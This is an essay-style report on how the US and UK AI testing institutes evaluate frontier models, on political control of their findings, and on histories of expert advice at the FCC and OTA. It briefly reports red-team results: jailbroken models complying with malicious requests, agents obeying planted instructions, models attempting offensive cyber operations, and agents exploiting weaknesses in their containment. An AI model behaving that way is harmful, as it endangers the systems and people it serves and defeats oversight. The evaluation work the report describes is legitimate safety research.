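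To reach that conclusion, AISI had to treat Zero Energy as a "hardened target". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Evasion cannot be tested on a network without a security team. The two evaluations are compatible if a network with Credential Guard off and nobody on watch counts as hardened but not as fully hardened. Further runs would not settle where to draw that line, because it depends on which networks the threshold was meant to protect.

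OpenAI decided what would follow from crossing its own threshold. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for vetted security users. AISI's endorsement makes the rating harder for critics to dismiss and would make lowering it later awkward for OpenAI. A fixed number, such as the EU's threshold for training computation, leaves much less to interpretation but measures the danger less directly.

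### American and Chinese models compared

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek involved similar choices, and a politician attached much more importance to the results. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model outperformed DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The widest gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also calculated that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

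The differences in security were starker. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions they came across during a task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

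Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes modified open-weight models, called CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece and objected that it offered no evidence of hidden spyware or of models sending users' data to China. CAISI's benchmarks measured other weaknesses, so his objection weakens Lutnick's sweeping conclusion more than it weakens the scores.

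There are stronger criticisms of which models the evaluation compared and which risks it measured. For a company that wants to run a model on its own machines, the most relevant American model was gpt-oss, the only one of the four whose weights it could download. An average across American models is a broader comparison of the two countries' industries. The evaluation also tested for narratives that Beijing favours but not for those that Washington favours, and someone choosing a chatbot for schools in a third country might have wanted both.

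The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be explained by a slightly unfair comparison, and companies had good reason to take it seriously. But the scores cannot show that using DeepSeek is shortsighted. A firm that runs the model on an isolated computer to summarise its own documents is far less exposed to planted instructions than one whose agent reads email from strangers. Jeffrey made the same point about the vaccine, but Lutnick gave one answer for every use.

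### Who decides what to look for

CAISI was following government instructions when it tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives. In June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the centre, it told the centre to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and to look for hidden weaknesses and malign foreign influence in them. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published the next month, called for evaluations of Chinese models in particular.

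The same change dropped or demoted other subjects. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Three months earlier, Will Knight had reported in Wired that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its terms for researchers working with the institute, and had asked them for less "ideological bias" in models.

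The phrase "demonstrable risks" also sets a standard of evidence. An evaluator who may study only dangers that can already be demonstrated will raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers that have yet to appear, such as a loss of control over future systems. In this case a minister, rather than a scientist in the laboratory, did the weighing of errors that Rudner describes, and wrote the result into the mandate before any test began.

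Britain made a similar choice when it renamed AISI in February 2025. The institute's original remit ranged from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

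Kyle judged that other dangers deserved the institute's time more than bias did, though no experiment had shown that biased models do little harm. A minister is entitled to make that judgement and answer for it. The separation view requires this, since elected officials are supposed to set the questions. But if AISI publishes careful measurements of hacking ability and no findings on, for example, how models treat job applicants, the public may assume there is nothing to find.

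### Finding out how far the two come apart

The argument from inductive risk shows that values enter an evaluation, but not how much they change its results. Governments could measure this by giving the complete records of the Zero Energy runs to evaluators from AISI, CAISI, the AI Office and a private company such as Irregular. Each team would independently count the successful break-ins, state whether the target was hardened, decide whether the models met OpenAI's threshold and recommend what to do. Beforehand, half of each team could read a briefing on the consequences of missed dangers, and the other half one on the consequences of false alarms.

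If the teams agreed on everything except the recommendation, institutes could safely endorse a rating, as AISI did, and leave the response to officials. If they agreed on the number of break-ins but disagreed over the label "hardened", or if the briefings changed their answers, evaluators would do better to report only the count and the test conditions, and let an accountable official apply the label in public. A second exercise could have each team design its own test of the same model with the same budget. Large differences between the teams, like those between the pathologists who read the dioxin slides, would mean that test designs needed outside scrutiny before anyone ran them.

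Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 is not a substitute, because AISI and CAISI wrote it together and could settle their differences before publication. AISI and Irregular did work separately, and their different conclusions about hardened targets suggest that evaluators will agree more easily on counts than on labels.

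## What studies of government experts show about conflict and cooperation

Nobody has compared AI evaluators in this way, so some of the most detailed evidence on whether advising and policymaking interfere with each other concerns older kinds of government expert. Economists at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, helped design several policies in the 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until 1995, refused to recommend policies for most of its existence. Both cases are histories rather than experiments, so they can show how closeness to decision-makers worked in particular circumstances, but not how often it works that way.

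### Economists at the telephone regulator

Zarkin, whose scale of expert roles runs from technician to initiator, chose to study the FCC because conditions there favoured experts. Telecommunications was a complex subject, Congress had given the agency a broad mandate, and all three chairmen of the period supported deregulation and generally liked to involve economists. The most prominent economists worked in the Office of Plans and Policy, a research team that reported directly to the commissioners rather than to the bureaus that carried out policy. Zarkin therefore thought they would very likely act as formulators, who design a policy at officials' request. They did so in only one of three decisions between 1982 and 1989.

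That decision concerned who should pay for local telephone lines. AT&T, which had a near-monopoly, had kept local service cheap by overcharging for long-distance calls, but an antitrust settlement announced in 1982 forced it to give up its local businesses. Staff in the FCC's Common Carrier Bureau wanted to keep local bills low by assigning artificially high costs to long-distance companies. The economists objected because they thought prices should reflect the cost of each additional unit of service. They supported a monthly charge of $2 for households and $4 for businesses, which would raise about half the extra money that local companies needed. Long-distance companies would pay the rest, and after five years the customers' charges would cover the full amount.

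The commission asked for public comments on this plan, the bureau's scheme and two mixtures of them. Heavily influenced by the economists, it then adopted something close to what they wanted. Consumer groups, state regulators and small telephone companies feared the policy would hurt poorer and rural customers, and members of Congress introduced bills to block it. The FCC headed off the bills by accepting limits from Senator Robert Dole, which were a year's delay, discretion for rural companies and a $4 ceiling until 1990.

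In 1986 the FCC decided how telephone companies could sell data-processing services. Older rules had required them to use separate subsidiaries, so that they could not use a telephone monopoly to crush competitors. The new policy, Open Network Architecture, instead required each company to divide its network into components that any competitor could connect to on equal terms. Chairman Mark Fowler strongly favoured the policy, which adapted an idea the FCC had used for long-distance competition ten years earlier. Zarkin found no evidence that economists helped design the policy or that anyone considered alternatives, and classed the economists as technicians.

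There was little political opposition to Open Network Architecture, perhaps because it left so many of the details to the companies. Their plans were complicated and inconsistent, and an appeals court struck down parts of the FCC's order on legal technicalities before any plan took effect. Economists might not have foreseen the court's objections, so the outcome doesn't show that leaving economists out produced a worse policy.

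The economists initiated the third decision, on how to limit AT&T's prices. The old formula let a monopoly cover its costs and earn a fixed rate of profit, which rewarded it for exaggerating its costs. The economists took up Stephen Littlechild's proposal for British Telecom, which let prices rise each year by slightly less than inflation and let the company keep whatever it saved. Chairman Dennis Patrick had shown no interest in changing the formula until the economists persuaded him.

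Members of Congress, state regulators and AT&T's competitors thought the effects of the FCC's proposal were too uncertain. The FCC responded with a more detailed plan and a computer simulation of how consumers' rates would change under it. It later added tighter limits on price rises and a minimum price to stop AT&T from driving competitors out of business by undercutting them.

Participation could start to distort advice at this point. An agency that builds a simulation to reassure critics of its own plan has a reason to choose favourable assumptions, and its economists had proposed the plan. But Zarkin studied how deeply the economists were involved in each policy, not whether their forecasts proved accurate, so the study cannot show whether taking part made their analysis worse.

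### What explained the economists' role

Zarkin expected five factors to affect how far experts get involved. "Tractability" means how confident leaders are that analysis will reduce their uncertainty about a problem. "Analogy" means reusing a policy that the same organisation designed for a different problem, while "policy transfer" means borrowing one from another organisation, state or country.

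| Factor | Local line charges (formulators) | Data processing (technicians) | Price limits (initiators) | Did the cases bear out the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of leaders' preferences | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Yes, experts did more when leaders had weaker preferences |
| Tractability | Low | High | High | No, there was no pattern |
| Analogy | No | Yes | No | Yes, but from one example |
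| Policy transfer | No | No | Yes | Yes, but from one example |
| Political conflict | High | Low | High | Partly, and the timing is awkward |

The evidence is clearest that leaders' preferences affect whether experts take part in design. The economists had little to design when Fowler already knew what he wanted, but they supplied a scheme when he favoured competition and had no particular one in mind. Patrick had no view on the price formula, so the economists could raise the subject and offer an answer. Zarkin calls this result intuitive and suggests that favourable preferences among leaders may be necessary for experts to take part in design, but not sufficient.

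The evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests, because the explanation works only if leaders formed their preferences independently of the experts. Zarkin infers Fowler's strong preference in 1986 partly from Fowler's support for market efficiency after the decision on local line charges, which economists had shaped. The economists may have had less to do in 1986 because they had already won the general argument. If so, experts could have the most influence when their visible role is small.

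The prediction about tractability failed. Leaders doubted that analysis could predict the effect of the line charges, yet economists designed them. Leaders were confident in the analysis of both later policies, but economists started one and had almost no part in the other. Zarkin also expected experts to do more when conflict was low and confidence high, but the opposite happened with the data-processing decision.

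Economists did the most work on the two decisions with the most political conflict. The conflict over price limits, however, came after economists had designed the policy, so it cannot explain why they were involved. The remaining factors are hard to separate, because the only decision based on an analogy also had the least conflict and the strongest preferences among leaders, and any of the three could have kept economists out.

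After studying the cases, Zarkin added two hypotheses: experts play a larger part when a problem is new, and when their discipline bears directly on the design. Economic theory had much to contribute on prices but less on how to divide up a telephone network. Both hypotheses are plausible for AI, where ministers have few precedents to copy, but they need to be tested on decisions other than the three Zarkin drew them from.

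Zarkin presents the study as a first step. It covers one profession in one agency, under chairmen who broadly shared the economists' enthusiasm for markets. None of the cases involves experts working closely with a leader who dislikes their conclusions, or acting as honest brokers who compare options without favouring one. The FCC has since reorganised, and in 2018 it brought its scattered economists together in one office. *Reorganization of Economists at the FCC* (Ellig, Leighton and McHenry, 2025) examines the change in terms of decision rights, control systems and culture, which matter as well as an expert's place on the organisation chart.

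### An office with masters in both parties

The OTA worked on the opposite principle from the FCC's economists. Congress created it in 1972 for two purposes that were hard to reconcile. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who championed it in the House, wanted early warning of harm from new technologies. Most members cared more about getting technical advice from outside the President's agencies. According to Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, the second purpose prevailed from the start.

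The original bill would have let the President appoint some members of the governing board. The House gave all the seats to members of Congress instead, and the final board had six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. A separate council of outside experts was supposed to bring in ideas. When its members began suggesting study topics at their first meeting with the board, Representative Charles Mosher warned them that Congress would "immediately rebel" at any sign that the office was making policy decisions. The board then approved the first study, on generic drugs, without waiting for the council's opinion.

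Close control by politicians soon damaged the office. *Science and Congress* (Keiper 2005), drawing on the work of the political scientist Bruce Bimber, recounts that several board members placed their own staff there in its early years. In 1977 a Republican left the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to monopolise the office, and Daddario, who resigned as its director that year, denied that Kennedy had forced him out. The evidence shows that members distrusted the office, but it doesn't show that Kennedy's allies altered its findings. That distrust was itself a serious problem for an adviser, as the Red Book committee would later argue about agencies that assess chemicals.

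Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware, became director and took control of hiring. He later told Keiper that when a senator privately threatened to halve the budget, he replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. The board members lost their power to install staff, and the office survived.

Peterson then tried to set the agenda as well. His staff consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up a list of subjects that included population growth. Senator Orrin Hatch objected strongly to that subject because it touched on contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half. He blamed Hatch's attacks, while Kunkle gives more weight to Congress's general dislike of an office that wanted autonomy. Peterson's deputy thought Peterson's environmental convictions made objective analysis difficult. Whatever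 the exact mix of reasons, Congress had tolerated its lack of control over the office's staffing but would not let the office choose its own subjects.

John Gibbons, a physicist who ran the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from 1979 to 1993, accepted that limit. A committee chairman normally had to request each study with the agreement of the committee's most senior minority-party member, and the board had to approve it. The staff then consulted people on opposing sides, and about 2,000 outsiders took part in the office's work each year. The reports set out policy options without recommending one. That made the OTA one of the clearest public examples of Zarkin's honest broker.

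Under Gibbons, OTA staff briefed members of Congress, testified at hearings, commented on draft bills and advised congressional aides behind the scenes. The people who requested a study were the ones who would use it, which is the kind of contact that supporters of embedded experts want, but Congress still chose among the options. The OTA's experience in these years is evidence that experts can work closely with decision-makers without taking part in the decision.

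Some of the advice evidently had an effect. In 1983 a congressional committee asked the office to examine lie detectors. The office reviewed the research and found no scientific support for using them to screen employees for security, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers. In 1994 the office examined the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers, and Congress used the office's options to save several hundred million dollars.

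Such direct links were uncommon. Bimber, quoted by Keiper, thought the office "did not swing votes" but helped committees frame issues. Most congressional staff who answered surveys called the reports useful, though nobody knows how many of them had read one. Gibbons once had to explain to a senator who wanted a summary on an index card that it would be hard to fit.

The political setting helps to explain why the OTA's experts avoided taking sides. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber develops a theory linking experts' strategies to the structure of the institution they serve, and compares the OTA with Congress's other support agencies. According to Kunkle's later encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, Bimber concluded that the pluralism of Congress leads to more objective advice than executive agencies receive. The OTA depended on both parties for its money,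 and a recommendation that pleased one could have lost it the other's support. Its staff therefore had a practical reason to be neutral, whatever they personally believed.

An adviser who serves one leader has less protection and less reason to be neutral. In the early 1970s some of President Nixon's scientific advisers testified to Congress against his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. Nixon regarded this as insubordination and abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in January 1973. These advisers had far more access to a decision-maker than most scientists get, but Nixon had already chosen his policy, and their access did not make him more willing to listen.

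### A technical finding with a policy attached

The OTA's hardest test also came from missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The next year the OTA published a background paper on space-based lasers and similar weapons. Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became defence secretary, wrote the paper, which had not gone through the office's usual panel of outsiders with conflicting views.

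Carter concluded that the defence was so unlikely to work as advertised that neither the public's hopes nor the country's policy should rest on it. This conclusion combines a technical estimate with policy advice. A reader who accepted the estimate could still have supported a partial defence, or research in case the odds improved. The OTA had built its reputation by leaving such policy judgments to Congress.

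The dispute that followed shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge bias in a technical report. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of the OTA of putting a political aim, discrediting the programme, ahead of balanced analysis. It also pointed out that experts from the missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. Three analysts who reviewed the paper for Gibbons commended it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage called them unsympathetic to missile defence. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a Congressional Research Service report, describes both sides. Rush Holt, a congressman who defended the OTA, gave a simpler explanation, that its staff could see the technology would not work as claimed and said so.

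The office followed its usual procedure for a second report, in 1985, which was more balanced and equivocal but still gave the programme's supporters little hope. A third, in 1988, concluded that at best the system could destroy "a modest fraction" of the Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to argue for cutting the programme back, and many Republicans came to resent the office. Its procedures could make a report fairer, but a finding that a favourite project would fail would still have political effects. An AI evaluator who reports that a safeguard does not work may face the same reaction, even without commenting on policy.

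Even the OTA's less controversial studies may not have been neutral. Richard Sclove argued in a 2010 report for the Wilson Center that the office sometimes encouraged the false belief that policy analysis can be objective, even though its staff made value judgements in framing its studies. Listing options leaves the choice to politicians, but someone has already decided which options to include.

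### Why Congress closed the office

After Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, they stopped funding the OTA. The closure saved $22 million a year and eliminated all 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Critics in Congress argued that the office duplicated the work of other agencies and that its reports, which usually took 18 months to two years, often came too late to affect a vote. Keiper adds that many leading Republicans thought the office was too liberal but rarely admitted this publicly.

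*The Death of an Agency* (Bimber, 1998) attributes the decision to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to its tiny budget, low political visibility and lack of a constituency. Republicans wanted to look serious about cutting spending, but powerful groups protected most larger targets. Almost nobody outside a few committees would miss the OTA. It had worked mainly for committee chairmen, so the many new members of Congress barely knew it existed.

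Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that the OTA made few enemies by avoiding controversy but had nobody to defend it, and that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. In an encyclopedia entry, Kunkle similarly blames the decision to give up advocacy, which made the office hard to distinguish from the Congressional Research Service, a larger body that also supplied members with information.

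The OTA's history makes this doubtful. Peterson had tried a more assertive approach, and Congress nearly closed the office in the 1970s. An office allied with the Democrats would have been an even more obvious target for the Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995. That Congress kept its other support agencies, including the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office, which also serve both parties.

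A better explanation may be that the OTA had no fixed place in the work of Congress, even though its neutrality kept it credible. Cato Unbound quotes Bimber's observation that its contribution "was not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". Legislators regularly need the budget office's estimates of what proposed laws would cost, but they could pass a law on almost any technology without reading an OTA report.

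Congress never repealed the law that set up the OTA. Members of Congress still needed technical advice, and some relied on the National Academies, which the government can ask for expert reports. The Academies usually require a panel to agree on specific recommendations. Roger Herdman, the OTA's last director, later worked at the Academies and said that they sometimes chose panels to avoid conflicting views. These practices can give politicians a clear answer, but they may also hide the disagreement politicians most need to know about. Many of the Academies' studies for Congress depend on money that passes through an executive agency, which may oppose the study and delay the payment.

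Other members asked people they knew. In 2001 Senator Hatch, who generally opposed abortion, was deciding whether to support research that destroys human embryos to obtain stem cells. Congressional Quarterly reported that he decided in favour on the advice of a University of Utah paediatrician he knew and trusted and a cancer researcher he regularly consulted. Hatch used technical advice that might have changed his vote because he trusted the people who gave it. Nobody had to make sure that he also heard from researchers who disagreed, although the OTA's procedures would have required it.

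### When leaders already know what they want

These histories support part of the case for closeness. Patrick adopted price limits because economists could reach him directly and keep arguing. Hatch listened to scientists he trusted. Both men were undecided, or at least open to persuasion, when the experts arrived. Nixon, by contrast, had already made up his mind, and he got rid of his advisers.

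Closeness can also seem more influential than it is. Fowler and his economists both favoured competition, and that agreement may explain both why he wanted them nearby and why he adopted their plan. A researcher who only counted how often chairmen followed the advice of nearby economists would then mistake prior agreement for the effect of closeness. Earlier studies that Zarkin reviews suggest that officials only occasionally use expert knowledge to decide what to do. They more often use it to justify what they already prefer, or to placate opponents who complain that they are doing nothing. Claire Dunlop, one of the scholars Zarkin cites, found that governments sometimes create expert groups specifically to give advice that matches their preferences.

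The evidence that closeness distorts the content of advice is weaker. Board members could place staff in the early OTA, which created an opportunity for distortion and destroyed trust, but the surviving complaints are mostly about appointments and choice of subject. The makers of the FCC's simulation of telephone bills could also have been tempted to distort their results, but there is no proof that they did. To separate distortion from honest agreement, a researcher would need to know what the experts concluded before they learned what their superiors wanted. The FDA's files on aducanumab come close to showing this, because they record the statisticians' objections as well as the decision to approve the drug.

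Leaders also have influence that does not depend on personal closeness. For example, a minister who cannot edit a finding may still control whether its author is allowed to publish it. In *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy*, Wagner (2026) finds little in the design of American administrative law to reassure the public that agency experts can provide reliable science. Wagner is concerned about the position that the law gives to political officials in the agencies and the White House, whichever president is in office. Moving scientists to another building or telling them to offer options instead of recommendations would not change that position.

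## How closeness to political leaders has affected the US and UK testing institutes

American political officials intervened at CAISI several times in 2026. They pushed out a new director in April, gave the main cyber test to other agencies in June, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, and by October planned to move three of its senior staff into the White House. AISI, which has no more legal power than CAISI, also moved closer to its head of government that year but kept publishing. Supporters of embedded experts expect closeness to leaders to bring influence, while supporters of separation expect it to reduce independence. The two institutes provide evidence on both expectations from AI itself, although much of the American account comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

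### Who should test American models

Until the spring of 2026, CAISI was the main federal body that tested AI models before release and told the public how they compared. Then the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos drew more senior officials into the subject. Two of them, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who works in the White House, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was a victory for both men.

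*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not name CAISI. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The three agencies had to consult Commerce on both tasks. Before designating a "covered frontier model", the NSA's director must consult officials including Cairncross and the President's science adviser, but none of the required officials is from Commerce. Some officials were annoyed because they thought Trump had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

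The change had some merit, since the NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks and can use secret information that a civilian office may never see. The choice of the other two agencies is harder to defend. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide effort, and that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order did not make clear who would do the technical work of building a benchmark. CAISI's testers may therefore have had more to do than the order suggests. Transformer mentioned reports that summer that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

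OpenAI supported CAISI, speaking to officials about preserving the centre's power and publicly calling for it to have more resources and responsibilities. That support is weak evidence that CAISI tests rigorously, because a developer may prefer a familiar tester that cannot delay a release if the alternative is security officials who might.

David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's AI czar until March, worried that an overzealous process could slow companies down no matter who ran it. According to the Brennan Center, an earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days for its review, and Sacks dropped his opposition after the period fell to 30 days. Although he no longer held a White House post, he had a more visible effect on how much time the testers would get than any tester did.

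### The instruction to stop publishing

Within about a week of the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to the Journal's sources. White House officials had also made the centre take down a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued testing models for the government.

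Testers have good reason to keep their questions secret, because developers can train a model on questions that have circulated widely, and its score will then exaggerate its ability. In October Scale AI, which had built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, kept the data for its 600 questions private for this reason. It still disclosed how some 30 models had performed, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models were about 67% accurate, and models usually answered a question even when they had recognised that the knowledge could also serve a harmful purpose. Whether to publish cyber scores is a harder question, because they might help a criminal choose a model, but AISI does publish them.

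On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. He supported the administration's emphasis on security and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, so he asked only that the White House let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

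Four weeks later the centre did publish an assessment, written jointly with AISI, of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST reported that the Chinese model scored 32% on a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and that it did better than the most cyber-capable open-weight model available in June. The testers also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials may have made an exception because the developer was Chinese, or because AISI could have published the results alone.

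In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports in a letter telling Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its evaluations of Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study the subject and publish "as appropriate". Khanna asked why officials had blocked reports and removed two directors.

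A wish to hide politically embarrassing findings doesn't easily explain this omission. Lutnick had been eager to publicise CAISI's unflattering results on DeepSeek in 2025, and American politicians risk little by criticising Chinese propaganda. Officials may have wanted to avoid offending Beijing, or they may have applied a general preference for secrecy without looking closely at what it covered. CAISI had also lost two directors between April and July, so it may have lacked someone with the standing to argue for publication.

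The original reason for the halt should have expired on 3 August, when the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. In November the Associated Press was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

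CAISI still published some guidance, however. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The practices draw partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them, and to build ways of stopping an agent quickly. This is useful public work, and the NSA's involvement may have given it more weight. But a bank deciding whether to use a particular American model could not use the guidance to find out how that model had done in CAISI's tests.

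Outsiders never had a right to see CAISI's test results. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI had published results because its leaders chose to and nobody stopped them, so officials could order it to stop without having to defend the order in public.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

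On 2 June, Trump signed an order that expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, directed Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. As written, the restriction also covered AISI's testers. Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, and the company took the models down.

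The tip that led to the ban apparently came from another company. The Brennan Center describes a warning that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, and Axios reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Chris Fall, its director at the time, was briefed on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the Monday after the ban.

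The more powerful participants were outside CAISI. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, including Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the White House staff secretary, but nobody from CAISI. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House aide pushed for terms friendlier to industry.

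CAISI is part of the department that issued the ban, but this evidently gave it little say. Amazon had the attention of a Treasury Secretary whom others in the White House trusted, which was more useful.

Evaluators could also have checked the alleged loophole by measuring how reliably the trick worked, whether it worked on rival companies' models, and how much it helped someone who already knew how to hack. If tests had shown that it worked only occasionally, or equally well on models that remained on sale, Commerce might have asked Anthropic for a repair instead of cutting off every foreign user. No published account shows that Lutnick asked CAISI for such a comparison before signing. Fall's meetings may have influenced the terms on which Anthropic could restore access, but the published accounts credit Bessent and Wiles.

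OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, which later approved the model. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to that decision too. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of how it decides to restrict advanced models. They warned that a "black-box" process might drive customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) is addressed to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, and to Wiles, Kratsios and Cairncross. The senators evidently did not know which of the six was in charge, and did not regard CAISI as able to tell them.

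### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials into the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce, a reasonable complaint after the export-control episode, and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

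On 8 November, Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the October plan in another form, and neither account establishes that any staff had moved. Cairncross and Kratsios may also have been helping to run CAISI for much longer, since Lutnick had reportedly invited them to manage it jointly around April. If so, the June instruction to stop publishing came from someone who already had a role in running CAISI at the Commerce Secretary's invitation.

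Critics told the agency that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings out of deference to the tech industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, objected that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thought decisions with such consequences for the public should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

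An informal reporting line makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. If a White House aide told CAISI by telephone to drop a finding, there might be no record of the instruction, and Lutnick could truthfully tell Congress that Commerce did not order it. A formal transfer would at least make that responsibility clear.

Others told the agency that being nearer to Trump might bring the centre prominence, and perhaps money. An office with about $10 million a year and no permanent head cannot easily get a cabinet secretary's attention. Three officials in the White House might hear about a planned ban in time to report their test results. But the plan would take senior people out of an already small centre, and the remaining staff might be no closer to the decisions and have less experienced managers.

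Early signs that CAISI will become more prominent are poor. In the autumn Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The members listed in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. On 3 December members of the task force met six signatories of the administration's voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the month, and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, as summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), included no role for CAISI in any of this.

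A month earlier, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, had asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders. Companies can limit an outside firm's access or end its work. CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements, but a developer risks more by offending a government office than by dropping a contractor.

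### The two budgets

CAISI has far less money than AISI, and more money is one benefit it might get from a powerful patron. Published comparisons of their funding differ widely because journalists have counted different sums. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) makes the British figure look 48 times the American one.

| Institute | Sum | What it covers | Source |
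|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | One year's allocation | Associated Press, November 2026 |
| CAISI | About $15 million | 2026, with half of a $10 million loan spread over two years | Transformer, summer 2026 |
| AISI | £66 million (about $88 million) | One year | AISI, mid-2026 |
| AISI | £360 million (about $480 million) | Period not given | The New York Times, May 2026 |

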